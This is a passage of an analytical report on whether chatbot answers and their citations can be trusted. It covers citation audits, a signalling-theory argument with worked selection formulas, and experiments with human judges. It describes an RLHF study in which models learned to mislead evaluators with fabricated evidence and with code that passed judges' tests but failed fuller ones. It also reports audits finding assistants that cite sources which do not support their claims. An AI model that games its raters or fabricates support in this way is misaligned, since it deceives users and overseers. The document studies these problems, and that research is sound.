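The best-known medical audit is SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier round, in which researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions typical of medical forums. Software split each answer into individual statements and checked them against the sources the model had given, covering more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The checking model agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Most of the tested models struggled to produce relevant sources. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

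"Fully supported" is a demanding standard because an answer fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten statements would pass only about 60% of the time. The same performance can therefore produce very different figures depending on whether answers or statements are counted.

In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers that the broadcasters had collected from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. For sourcing, they judged whether the source an assistant provided supported the claims in its answer, and rated any problem as minor or significant. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including claims that the cited source didn't contain, answers with no sources, and attributions that nobody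 could verify.

The rate varied widely between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Perplexity and Copilot in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. Gemini often wrote "according to RTVE" or similar without linking to the broadcaster it named. The EBU suggests that its own method may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The evaluators were not neutral, since they worked for organisations whose content the assistants use and whose readers they may take, but many of the errors were so plain that this hardly matters. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one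 about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the newest comparable audit, divided 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions into 24,060 statements. About 18% were headings or conversational text, 21% were factual statements with no citation, and 11% cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't read. The researchers used a model called HallOumi to estimate whether the cited pages supported the remaining 12,175 statements, and it found support for 47.1%. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, so the researchers corrected for its mistakes and estimated the true figure at 56.7%.

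Even with the correction, more than four in ten of these statements lacked support from their cited pages. If factual statements without a citation also count as unsupported, the share with support falls to about 40%. An unsupported statement can still be true, since the model may have learned it elsewhere or cited the wrong page, but the cited page's authority gives the reader no reason to believe it.

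*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), another audit of the same product, found much better results. The overviews cited credible sources, and about 11% of their claims were unsupported. The two studies may have used different definitions of a claim or different standards for support, and one covered only medical questions, so the gap doesn't show that the overviews became worse between May and October. The medical audit is more relevant to medical questions. Both found unsupported claims beside real links, so links to credible sites are not enough to justify trusting the summary.

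Better citations would make claims easier to check. Schreieder and colleagues point out that a citation placed directly after a claim lets the reader check it, while a quotation or highlighted passage also shows where in the source the support is. Of the studies they reviewed, 43% cited whole documents and only 12% cited individual sentences. A patient given an accurate link to a 60-page guideline may still have to read for an hour to check one claim.

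A source can fully support a claim and still be the wrong one to cite. When DW asked what Nvidia was famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia itself. Perplexity cited a French column as evidence of why people hate Tesla without disclosing that it was satire. A source's good record on one subject also may not apply to another. In an answer about bird flu, Gemini credited the expert consensus to "the BBC News and other health authorities". The BBC is not a health authority, though it has a long record of reporting what health authorities say.

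## Trust: the argument that only the appearance of expertise is left to reward

A chatbot's answer offers little evidence of experience, expertise or authoritativeness, which Google's raters use to judge trust. Someone deciding which of two answers deserves more trust therefore has little to judge by except the wording.

It is tempting to conclude that such a judge can reward only the appearance of expertise. The argument has five premises:

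1. Judges infer how far to trust an answer from source evidence and text evidence.
2. Source evidence can't separate two unsigned answers. If both come from one model, they share its record. If the developer hides the models' names, the judge has no record to apply.
3. Judges often can't verify what an answer says.
4. Surface cues cost a model no more when the answer is wrong than when it is right.
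5. Developers train models on these judgements, or use them to choose among answers.

If all this is true, the appearance of expertise should improve more than accuracy does. This weak claim allows accuracy to improve too, but the strong claim is that judges reward only the appearance, so accuracy doesn't improve at all. Under the weak claim, their ratings are a flawed but still useful guide to accuracy, whereas under the strong claim they are worthless for that purpose.

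### Why a credible signal has to be costly to fake

The premise about costs comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an economics paper about employers who can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. The paper distinguishes indices, which applicants can't change, such as age, from signals, which they can, such as education. Since anyone can get more education, Spence argued that it separates applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less, in effort as well as money.

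In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and the rest produce 2. Getting y units of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be true, even though the education taught them nothing useful for the job.

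Now suppose a new technology lets everyone get the same certificate for 0.1. Both groups would buy it and keep 1.9. If the groups are the same size, the employer would be paying 2 to workers who produce 1.5 on average. Once this became clear, the employer would stop paying extra for the certificate.

A chatbot's surface cues are like the easily obtained certificate, because a confident sentence about a drug dose takes about as much computing whether the dose is right or wrong. Spence also noted that signalling costs take the place of a reputation for people who, like job seekers, are not in the market often enough to build one. An unsigned answer has neither a columnist's reputation with readers nor an unknown applicant's costly degree.

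Language models have already weakened one signal of this kind by making writing easier to produce. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for jobs with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring showed effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once models were in wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

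Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it launched its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 52%, and fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar work. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

So judges can stop rewarding a cue when it becomes easy to produce. But these employers could see how well the people they hired did the work, and they could check reputation scores. A rater comparing two answers from one model usually doesn't find out which was right, and the model's reputation is the same for both.

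Ignoring a cue that takes little effort to produce doesn't help a judge find the better candidate either. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the market without a written signal, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or job completion in the real market, although the platform's tool had helped to write only about 17% of the proposals.

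Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared how complex the writing in preprints was, measured by the length of sentences and words, with whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication for papers written without a language model, but a lower chance for papers that showed signs of a model's help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

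This supports the premise about effort, because complex prose stopped indicating good research once it became easy to produce. But it counts against the conclusion, because the prose evidently didn't persuade the reviewers. They were experts in the field, though, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They had to guess from the abstracts who had used a model, and researchers with weaker results may have been more likely to use one.

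Writing can still signal ability when AI makes it easier to produce. In the theoretical model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) assumes that AI narrows the gap in effort between able and less able applicants but doesn't close it, because the less able still have to work harder to edit and check the output. A sufficiently impressive application can then still identify able applicants, but producing it may take more resources than the AI saves. Evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, separates the two groups using fewer resources.

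Vaccari's applicants are people who use AI. When a chatbot answers on its own, nobody has to do extra editing to make a wrong answer look good, so the premise about effort is more secure in that case. Chatbot answers do have an equivalent of the work trial, since style won't help a program pass a test.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how the premises work together. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a judge scores each one as follows:

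score = a × accuracy + b × cues + noise

Accuracy is how correct the answer is, cues are how expert it looks, and noise is everything else that affects the judge, such as tiredness. The weights a and b are how strongly the judge responds to accuracy and to cues. Accuracy, cues and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an expert-looking answer is no more likely than any other to be right. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

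The highest of 16 draws from such a distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. (A handy approximation from Chen and Tyler (1999) gives 1.76.) The standard deviation of the score is √(a² + b² + 1), and accuracy contributes to a high score in proportion to its weight. The chosen answer's accuracy is therefore above the model's average by

1.77 × a / √(a² + b² + 1)

standard deviations. The formula for cues is the same with b in place of the a on top.

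If the judge responds equally to accuracy and cues (a = b = 1), each rises by about 1.02 standard deviations, so appearance gains no advantage even though the cues take no effort to fake. If the judge can verify very little (a = 0.3 and b = 1), accuracy rises by 0.37 and cues by 1.22. Nearly two-thirds of the chosen answers would then be more accurate than the model's average answer, and more than nine in ten would look more expert.

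The argument therefore needs a slightly stronger premise than "judges often can't verify". It needs judges to respond more to cues than to accuracy.

These numbers are only illustrative. The weights are invented, and real answers may not follow a normal distribution. The example treats accuracy as a sliding scale, although a dose is usually either right or wrong, and uses it to stand in for the honesty and safety that Google also includes in trust. Accuracy and cues have no common unit, so the example measures each in standard deviations, and "more" means more relative to how much the model's answers normally vary. The developer in the example can only pick from answers the model already writes, whereas training changes the model and can produce answers unlike any it wrote before.

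### How well the premises hold

The premise about source evidence is correct for two answers from one model. If they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right based on the model's record alone, whether the model is right 60% or 90% of the time. But if the answers come from different models and the judge knows both records, the judge has good reason to lean towards the answer from the model with the better record. Developers have a sensible reason to hide the models' names, since ratings would otherwise partly measure how much people like the brand, but hiding them also removes this evidence. When both answers come from one model, its record can still be useful to a patient, because it may show that the model is too unreliable on the subject to follow either answer.

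The first premise leaves out checking the claim itself. A judge who looks up a dose in a formulary is relying neither on who wrote the answer nor on how it reads. Google expects its search raters to do a little checking of this kind, telling them to spend a few minutes on a page's main content and to try things out, such as using a calculator or adding a product to the shopping cart. Some claims in a chatbot's answer are just as easy to test. A judge can run a program, or follow a link to see whether a quotation is there.

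Checking takes time and the right tools, and effort alone may not be enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), most evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, even though they used the full three minutes allowed for the question-answering task. But even a judge who properly checks only one pair of answers in ten, and chooses by appearance in the other nine, gives accurate answers an advantage on average, so a in the formula is small but above zero.

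The premise about costs seems true of most surface cues, but the cues could still be informative. Spence's unequal costs are only one reason why a visible feature might go with a hidden quality. For example, a model may have learned to write "I'm not sure" mainly on questions it tends to get wrong. The phrase would then be useful to a reader even though it takes no extra effort to produce. It would work more like one of Spence's indices than like a signal, because it would be a by-product of how the model works and not something the model had been trained to display.

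Training can turn such an index into a signal. If raters mark down answers that contain "I'm not sure", training will make the phrase rarer, even on questions where it was warranted. A cue that was informative when researchers first measured it may therefore be much less informative a year later.

The last premise describes much of how developers build chatbots, but not all of it. Besides training a model on preference labels, they can have it write several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of answers as a measure of pressure, because choosing from more answers selects for higher rewards.

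Developers also train models on problems that software can check, such as maths questions with known answers and programs with tests, where the appearance of expertise is not rewarded. In the formula, a checker that measured accuracy perfectly would have a = 1, b = 0 and no noise, so choosing the best of 16 answers would raise accuracy by 1.77 and leave the cues unchanged. But a checker that looks only at the final number will also reward a model that reached it through bad reasoning, and no software can confirm that a chatbot was right to tell someone their chest pain could wait until Monday. Judgements by people or other models are likely to matter most for questions that software cannot check.

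### What the strong claim would require

Accuracy and cues may be correlated in practice. If their correlation is ρ, choosing the best of 16 raises accuracy by

1.77 × (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ + 1),

and the formula for cues has b + aρ on top. The weak claim is true whenever b is greater than a, unless accuracy and cues are perfectly correlated. The strong claim is true only if a + bρ is zero or less.

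| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on cues (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in accuracy | Change in cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.70 | +1.28 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | +0.37 | +1.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.37 | +1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | +1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.26 | +1.12 |

In the third row, the judge can't detect accuracy at all, but accuracy still improves because answers that look expert are right slightly more often. Accuracy fails to improve only if the judge ignores it and the cues are uncorrelated with it, or if the answers that look more expert are less accurate. Neither condition is among the five premises. A judge who "often can't verify" an answer may still be able to sometimes, and cues that are equally easy to produce for right and wrong answers could still correlate positively with accuracy.

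Selection lowers the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the cues. Among the chosen answers, those with weaker cues usually needed higher accuracy to win, so the two become negatively correlated even if they were independent at first. But with a = 0.3 and b = 1, the correlation among winners is only about −0.13, and a second round of selection at that correlation would still improve accuracy.

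A more serious problem is that the judge may occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount. In the original calculation, choosing from more answers never cancels the gain in accuracy. The answer chosen from 1,000 would be 0.67 standard deviations more accurate than average and 2.24 more expert-looking, the same ratio as before. But this calculation assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution.

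In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether selecting answers by score improves them can depend on the tails of the score's errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If the errors are independent of an answer's true value and have light tails, true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the errors instead have much heavier tails than the true value, the top scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the chosen answers end up no better than the model's average, as the strong claim holds.

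It is unclear which case applies to chatbots. Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, but they believe that errors and true value are not independent in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but some heavy-tailed errors can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal.

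Optimizing a measure of quality can even make answers worse if the measure's biggest errors occur on the worst answers. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct an example in which pushing the measure up drives the goal down to its minimum. For a chatbot, this might mean that the most impressive answers were the ones with the most invented detail. The example proves only that such an outcome is mathematically possible.

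To tell the strong claim from the weak one, researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the judges, such as an answer key or a check by specialists. They could then estimate *a* by showing judges pairs of answers written in the same style, only one of which is right. If *a* is zero, judges will pick the right answer half the time. Researchers could estimate *b* with pairs of answers that say the same thing, one in plainer language and the other in more expert-sounding language.

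Such a study would have to be fairly large. With a = 0.3, judges would prefer an answer that is one standard deviation more accurate only about 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an answer whose cues are stronger by the same amount. It would need about 280 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 58% from a coin toss. A study with 50 comparisons could easily find no significant preference for accuracy and wrongly appear to confirm the strong claim.

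Researchers should also measure accuracy before and after a developer trains a model on judgements. If the strong claim is right, ratings will rise but accuracy won't, whereas both could rise under the weak claim. Choosing the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers would help reveal heavy tails, because accuracy might level off or fall as the number grows.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of question, since the strong claim could be true of some and false of others. A programmer who runs the code gives accuracy a large weight, but may give it almost none when comparing two answers about a rare drug interaction. An average over both subjects would hide the difference.

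## Experiments with human judges

People who judge a model's answers respond to accuracy, but much more when an error is visible in the text than when they would have to look something up to find it. This mostly supports the weak claim, though one experiment fits the strong claim. Most of the experiments that checked judgements against an independent standard used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how people judge answers than of how often today's chatbots mislead them.

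### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. One instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for very simple or very technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, another marked several kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

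The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A judge who relied on tone would have tended to favour the less accurate answers. The study's only standard for accuracy was the researchers' own check, which is imperfect because they were testing their own hypothesis.

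Technical language had little effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors, even though the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers. The judges ignored a useful sign of accuracy in this sample when they looked for mistakes. That fits poorly with the idea that judges trust anything that sounds expert, although complex answers did tend to get higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.53). Assertiveness correlated more strongly with quality scores, at 0.68. Neither correlation proves that the style caused the score, since a good answer may sound more assertive simply because it has less to hedge.

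In a separate test with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less, but they still had some effect, which counts against the strong claim. Even this small effect may be partly spurious, because the error marks came from other crowdworkers rather than from fact-checking. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then marked faults to match.

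### Accuracy before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measures what happens when a developer trains a model on such judgements. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

The researchers used two small models. One read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer to a reading question was right. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions, and the researchers had an answer key for both tasks.

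| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, careful evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

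Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results don't come from the judges seeing more wrong answers. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The people whose evaluations trained that reward model had no time limit, so careful labels did not prevent the problem.

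The judges' comments help explain this result. Before training, the model often defended wrong answers badly. It might argue for one answer and finish by defending another, or invent evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One judge who saw made-up statistics wrote that they "indicate that the answer is correct". The model's programs also became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the judge's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

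So training mostly removed the faults that judges could see. The calculation with 16 answers treated the weight on accuracy, a, as fixed, but here a fell as the model improved its presentation. Judges who can detect some errors may fail to improve a model's accuracy if the model can learn to make errors they can't detect.

When the researchers instead trained the models on the answer key, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled judges far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem. The main result fits the strong claim for these tasks and time limits, since ratings rose but accuracy did not.

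It is less clear how far the result extends. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The judges had three minutes, so proper checking was almost impossible. These conditions may fairly represent a hurried crowdworker, but not a specialist with an afternoon to spend. In the programming task, the reward came from two simple tests rather than from people, though it matched the judges' decisions nearly as well as the judges matched each other. Both models were also tiny by current standards. A stronger model might have produced right answers more often, or more convincing defenses of wrong ones.

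### Citations that don't support the claim

Having people choose between two chatbots' answers comes closer to everyday use, because they ask their own questions and take as long as they like. From March to May 2025, visitors to the Search Arena website each asked a question, read answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 of these votes on 13 models.

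An extended Bradley–Terry model estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209) and longer answers (0.334). For about 800 conversations, a language model then compared the cited pages with the claims they were meant to support. Users favored answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as strongly as those with more supporting citations (0.29). If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the study's scale, would have about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with winning.

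Users therefore seem to have rewarded the presence of a citation and not its content. Audits of citations suggest that users have many chances to make this mistake. However, Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. A model that searches more widely may write better answers and also cite more pages, relevant or not. Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media tended to get slightly more. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. If so, some users considered whether a source suited their purpose.

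A further experiment hid the citations. Users compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in 544 votes, on a site where they did not expect the models to search. The version with search received 143 votes, the version without it received 156, and the rest were ties. But on questions that asked for a fact, users preferred the version with search, and the difference was significant. The number of citations can't explain this preference, because users didn't see any. They may have recognised better information, but the version with search also typically gave more precise figures, dates and names, which can impress a reader whether or not they are correct.

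The votes show that citations can work as a surface cue, which supports the weak claim. They don't test the strong claim, because nobody checked which of the two answers was more accurate. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That shows users weren't voting at random, but good presentation can sway experts too.

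### Lay readers and physicians

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined high-stakes answers that most readers can't check. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3. Four physicians rated the generated answers, and the researchers then classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 laypeople each read ten questions, each with one answer, and weren't told who had written it.

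| Laypeople's judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers, and readers were about as willing to act on them. But the high-accuracy answers scored a little better than the low-accuracy ones in every row, so readers may have noticed some of the difference in quality. They seem to have given accuracy a little weight.

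The evidence for the title's claim of overtrust is weaker than the table suggests. An answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician rejected it, for example if three said "maybe" and one said "yes". The physicians who sorted the answers also seem to have known that a model wrote them. In a follow-up, three of them rated both sets of answers and scored the AI's much lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians who weren't told the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The groups were small and contained different people, but some answers may have been rated low accuracy partly because a model wrote them. The doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, some with misspellings, so beating them was not a demanding test.

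Experts and lay readers can also value different things in the same kind of answer. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives lifestyle advice to people living with the effects of cancer, based on diaries they keep in an app. Nineteen users gave its tone an average of 4.32 out of 5, while six specialists from a cancer information service gave it 3.73. Two of the developers checked 66 claims about users' diaries and found that 21% didn't match the data. Users nevertheless tended to agree that the advice fitted their situation and that they would follow it (3.90 for both).

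These users had an unusual advantage because they had written the diaries and could in principle spot a false statement about their own sleep. The errors may have been too minor to matter to them, or they may not have looked for any. The study can't show whether either explanation is right, because the users and developers assessed different answers and all the groups were very small.

### One text under several names

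Some researchers give all the judges the same text and change only the stated author. Any difference in the ratings must then come from that change, so these experiments measure how much judges use source evidence when they have it.

In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl showed 1,029 people in Germany the same argument for the flu vaccine, written by medical experts. Some participants were told that the author was ChatGPT, some that it was the Standing Committee on Vaccination, the country's official advisory body, and some that the committee had used ChatGPT, while a fourth group saw no author. On a five-point scale, participants told ChatGPT was the author rated the argument 0.40 points weaker than those told it was the committee, and 0.22 points weaker than those who saw no author. The label accounted for about 2% of the variation in perceived strength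 and 5% of the variation in perceived correctness.

These effects are small for such a large difference in credentials, and they may be even smaller in ordinary reading, because the researchers explained the labels to participants and excluded 130 people who couldn't name the author correctly afterwards. The committee's argument "with ChatGPT" scored 0.25 points lower for strength and 0.43 lower for correctness than its argument alone, and did not score significantly better than ChatGPT's.

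Other label experiments found even smaller effects. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated human-written news stories, health articles, travel descriptions and jokes that were labeled as the work of a person, a person with AI assistance, or AI. The labels did not significantly affect how trustworthy or original the text seemed. Readers thought the creator was less qualified when the text was credited to AI (3.23 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for a person), and they were slightly less satisfied. Almost none of them mentioned the author when asked to explain their choices.

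Henestrosa's dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (University of Tübingen, 2025), reports similar results for longer texts. In four experiments, participants read an article about the spread of wolves in Germany and were told that either a journalist or an AI had written it. Credibility ratings were slightly higher for the journalist, but the difference was significant only in the last experiment. Emotional and judgemental wording lowered credibility for both stated authors, and had a larger effect than the author label. Most participants liked wolves, and ratings were lowest when the article took a negative view of them. Judges may therefore also reward agreement with their own opinions in place of accuracy. Henestrosa ran these experiments before ChatGPT's release, when AI would have been much less familiar to readers.

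The German committee's name probably made more difference than a journalist's because the mere fact that a human wrote something is hardly evidence of anything. The travel and health articles carried made-up names that no reader could have heard of. The vaccination committee is an institution with a public role and a record, and its name helped most among people who trusted it. Trust in AI, by contrast, did not narrow the gap. If this explanation is right, adding a byline to a chatbot's answer would change little unless the name meant something to the reader.

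It can be rational to rate the same words differently under different names. Suppose the committee is right about vaccines 98% of the time and a chatbot 85% of the time. A reader who can't check a claim should be more confident in it when it comes from the committee. The reader is wrong in the experiment only because the researchers put a false name on the text. A small label effect may therefore mean that people give too little weight to the source, at least for claims they can't check.

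Warnings about the source seem to have even less effect. Henestrosa also gave readers information about the strengths or limitations of text-generating AI just before they read a generated article, but this hardly changed their ratings. A chatbot's notice that it "can make mistakes" is shorter and more familiar, so it seems unlikely to have a larger effect.

Hiding the source can greatly affect which answer people prefer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which people preferred text from a model until they learned where it came from, and then preferred it less or not at all. The effect may depend on what else readers expect to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier study of Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.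 Expecting a mixture can't be the whole explanation, since the readers of the news, travel and health articles saw all three labels and trusted the texts equally.

### When judges notice errors

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, varied both the quality of the text and the authorship label on it. In January 2026, 505 people in the United States each rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance).

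Readers who saw no label were good at detecting fallacies. They rated comments with fallacies 2.40 out of 5 on average, while comments without fallacies averaged 3.84 across the whole study. Judges who had only the text gave a great deal of weight to its quality, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. But these errors were easier for them to catch, because a reader can find a fallacy without knowing any facts about the subject, and participants had just read a short introduction to fallacies.

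The human label made readers worse at judging bad reasoning. Comments with fallacies scored 3.35 when readers believed a person had written them and 3.37 when they believed a person had written them with AI assistance, but only 2.53 under the AI label. Compared with giving no label, telling readers that the author was human removed roughly two-thirds of the penalty for bad reasoning. Comments without fallacies got similar scores under every label. Readers given either of the two more trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, so they were probably reading less critically.

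*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found a similar pattern in how researchers edited scientific abstracts written by a person or a model. When they didn't know the source, they made fewer changes to the model's abstracts than to the human-written ones. When they were told the source, this weakly reversed, mainly because they changed the human-written abstracts less.

These results complicate the idea that judges are better off with source evidence. A trustworthy name is a good substitute for checking a fact the reader can't check, but not for reading the argument, because the writer's reputation doesn't make a fallacy valid. In Shekar and colleagues' label experiment, however, a doctor's name raised trust in the AI's high-accuracy answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. The two studies used different tasks, and the medical one had only 100 participants spread over three labels, so it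 deserves less weight. But it suggests that a respected name doesn't always increase trust in a poor answer.

Readers can also prefer the real experts' text when it's unlabelled. Before the label experiment, Beckmann and colleagues asked 294 people to rate eight arguments for the flu vaccine, four from ChatGPT and four from German health institutions, without saying which was which. Participants rated the institutions' arguments as significantly stronger and more correct, contrary to what the researchers had predicted from earlier work. ChatGPT's arguments, which came from the free version based on GPT-3, were shorter, simpler and more uneven. The researchers didn't establish whether the experts' arguments were in fact better, so participants may again have preferred longer and more detailed text.

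People also don't always like the cues that developers might expect them to. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred less human-like answers, and for sensible reasons. Participants in their user study felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. They also found it misleading when a model wrote "I can imagine that feeling". A judge who objects to that sentence is penalizing a small false claim, as someone applying Google's definition of trust should. But this claim is easy to catch, because everyone knows, or at least suspects, that a chatbot has no feelings to draw on.

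### Separating accuracy from appearance

Few of these experiments changed accuracy while keeping the presentation the same, or the reverse. When Hosking and colleagues gave answers a cautious tone, the answers also became shorter and the number of errors changed. Training on judgements changed the programs' arguments, evidence and style together. Shekar and colleagues' high- and low-accuracy answers responded to different questions, so the low-accuracy group may have contained the harder ones. Nahar and colleagues came closest, but they paired good and bad reasoning with different labels, not different styles, so we can't learn from their results whether a confident tone would hide a fallacy as well as a human name did.

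Another limitation of the label experiments, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out, is that they usually keep the real author the same, so they can measure the effect of the label but not of who wrote the text. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both, using relationship advice from people and from GPT-4 under true and false labels. But relationship advice has no answer key, so a design like this would need factual questions to measure accuracy.

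Without that separation, a judge can look much more perceptive than they are. Suppose that a model's confident answers are right 80% of the time and its cautious answers 60% of the time. A judge compares one of each and always picks the confident one, without checking anything. If the answers' errors are independent, then among the pairs in which exactly one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability

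(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6),

or about 73%. A researcher who compared these choices with an answer key might conclude that the judge could recognise accuracy. If the developer then trained the model to sound confident every time, the judge would have no cue left to follow and would pick the right answer only half the time.

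## Experiments with automated judges and reward models

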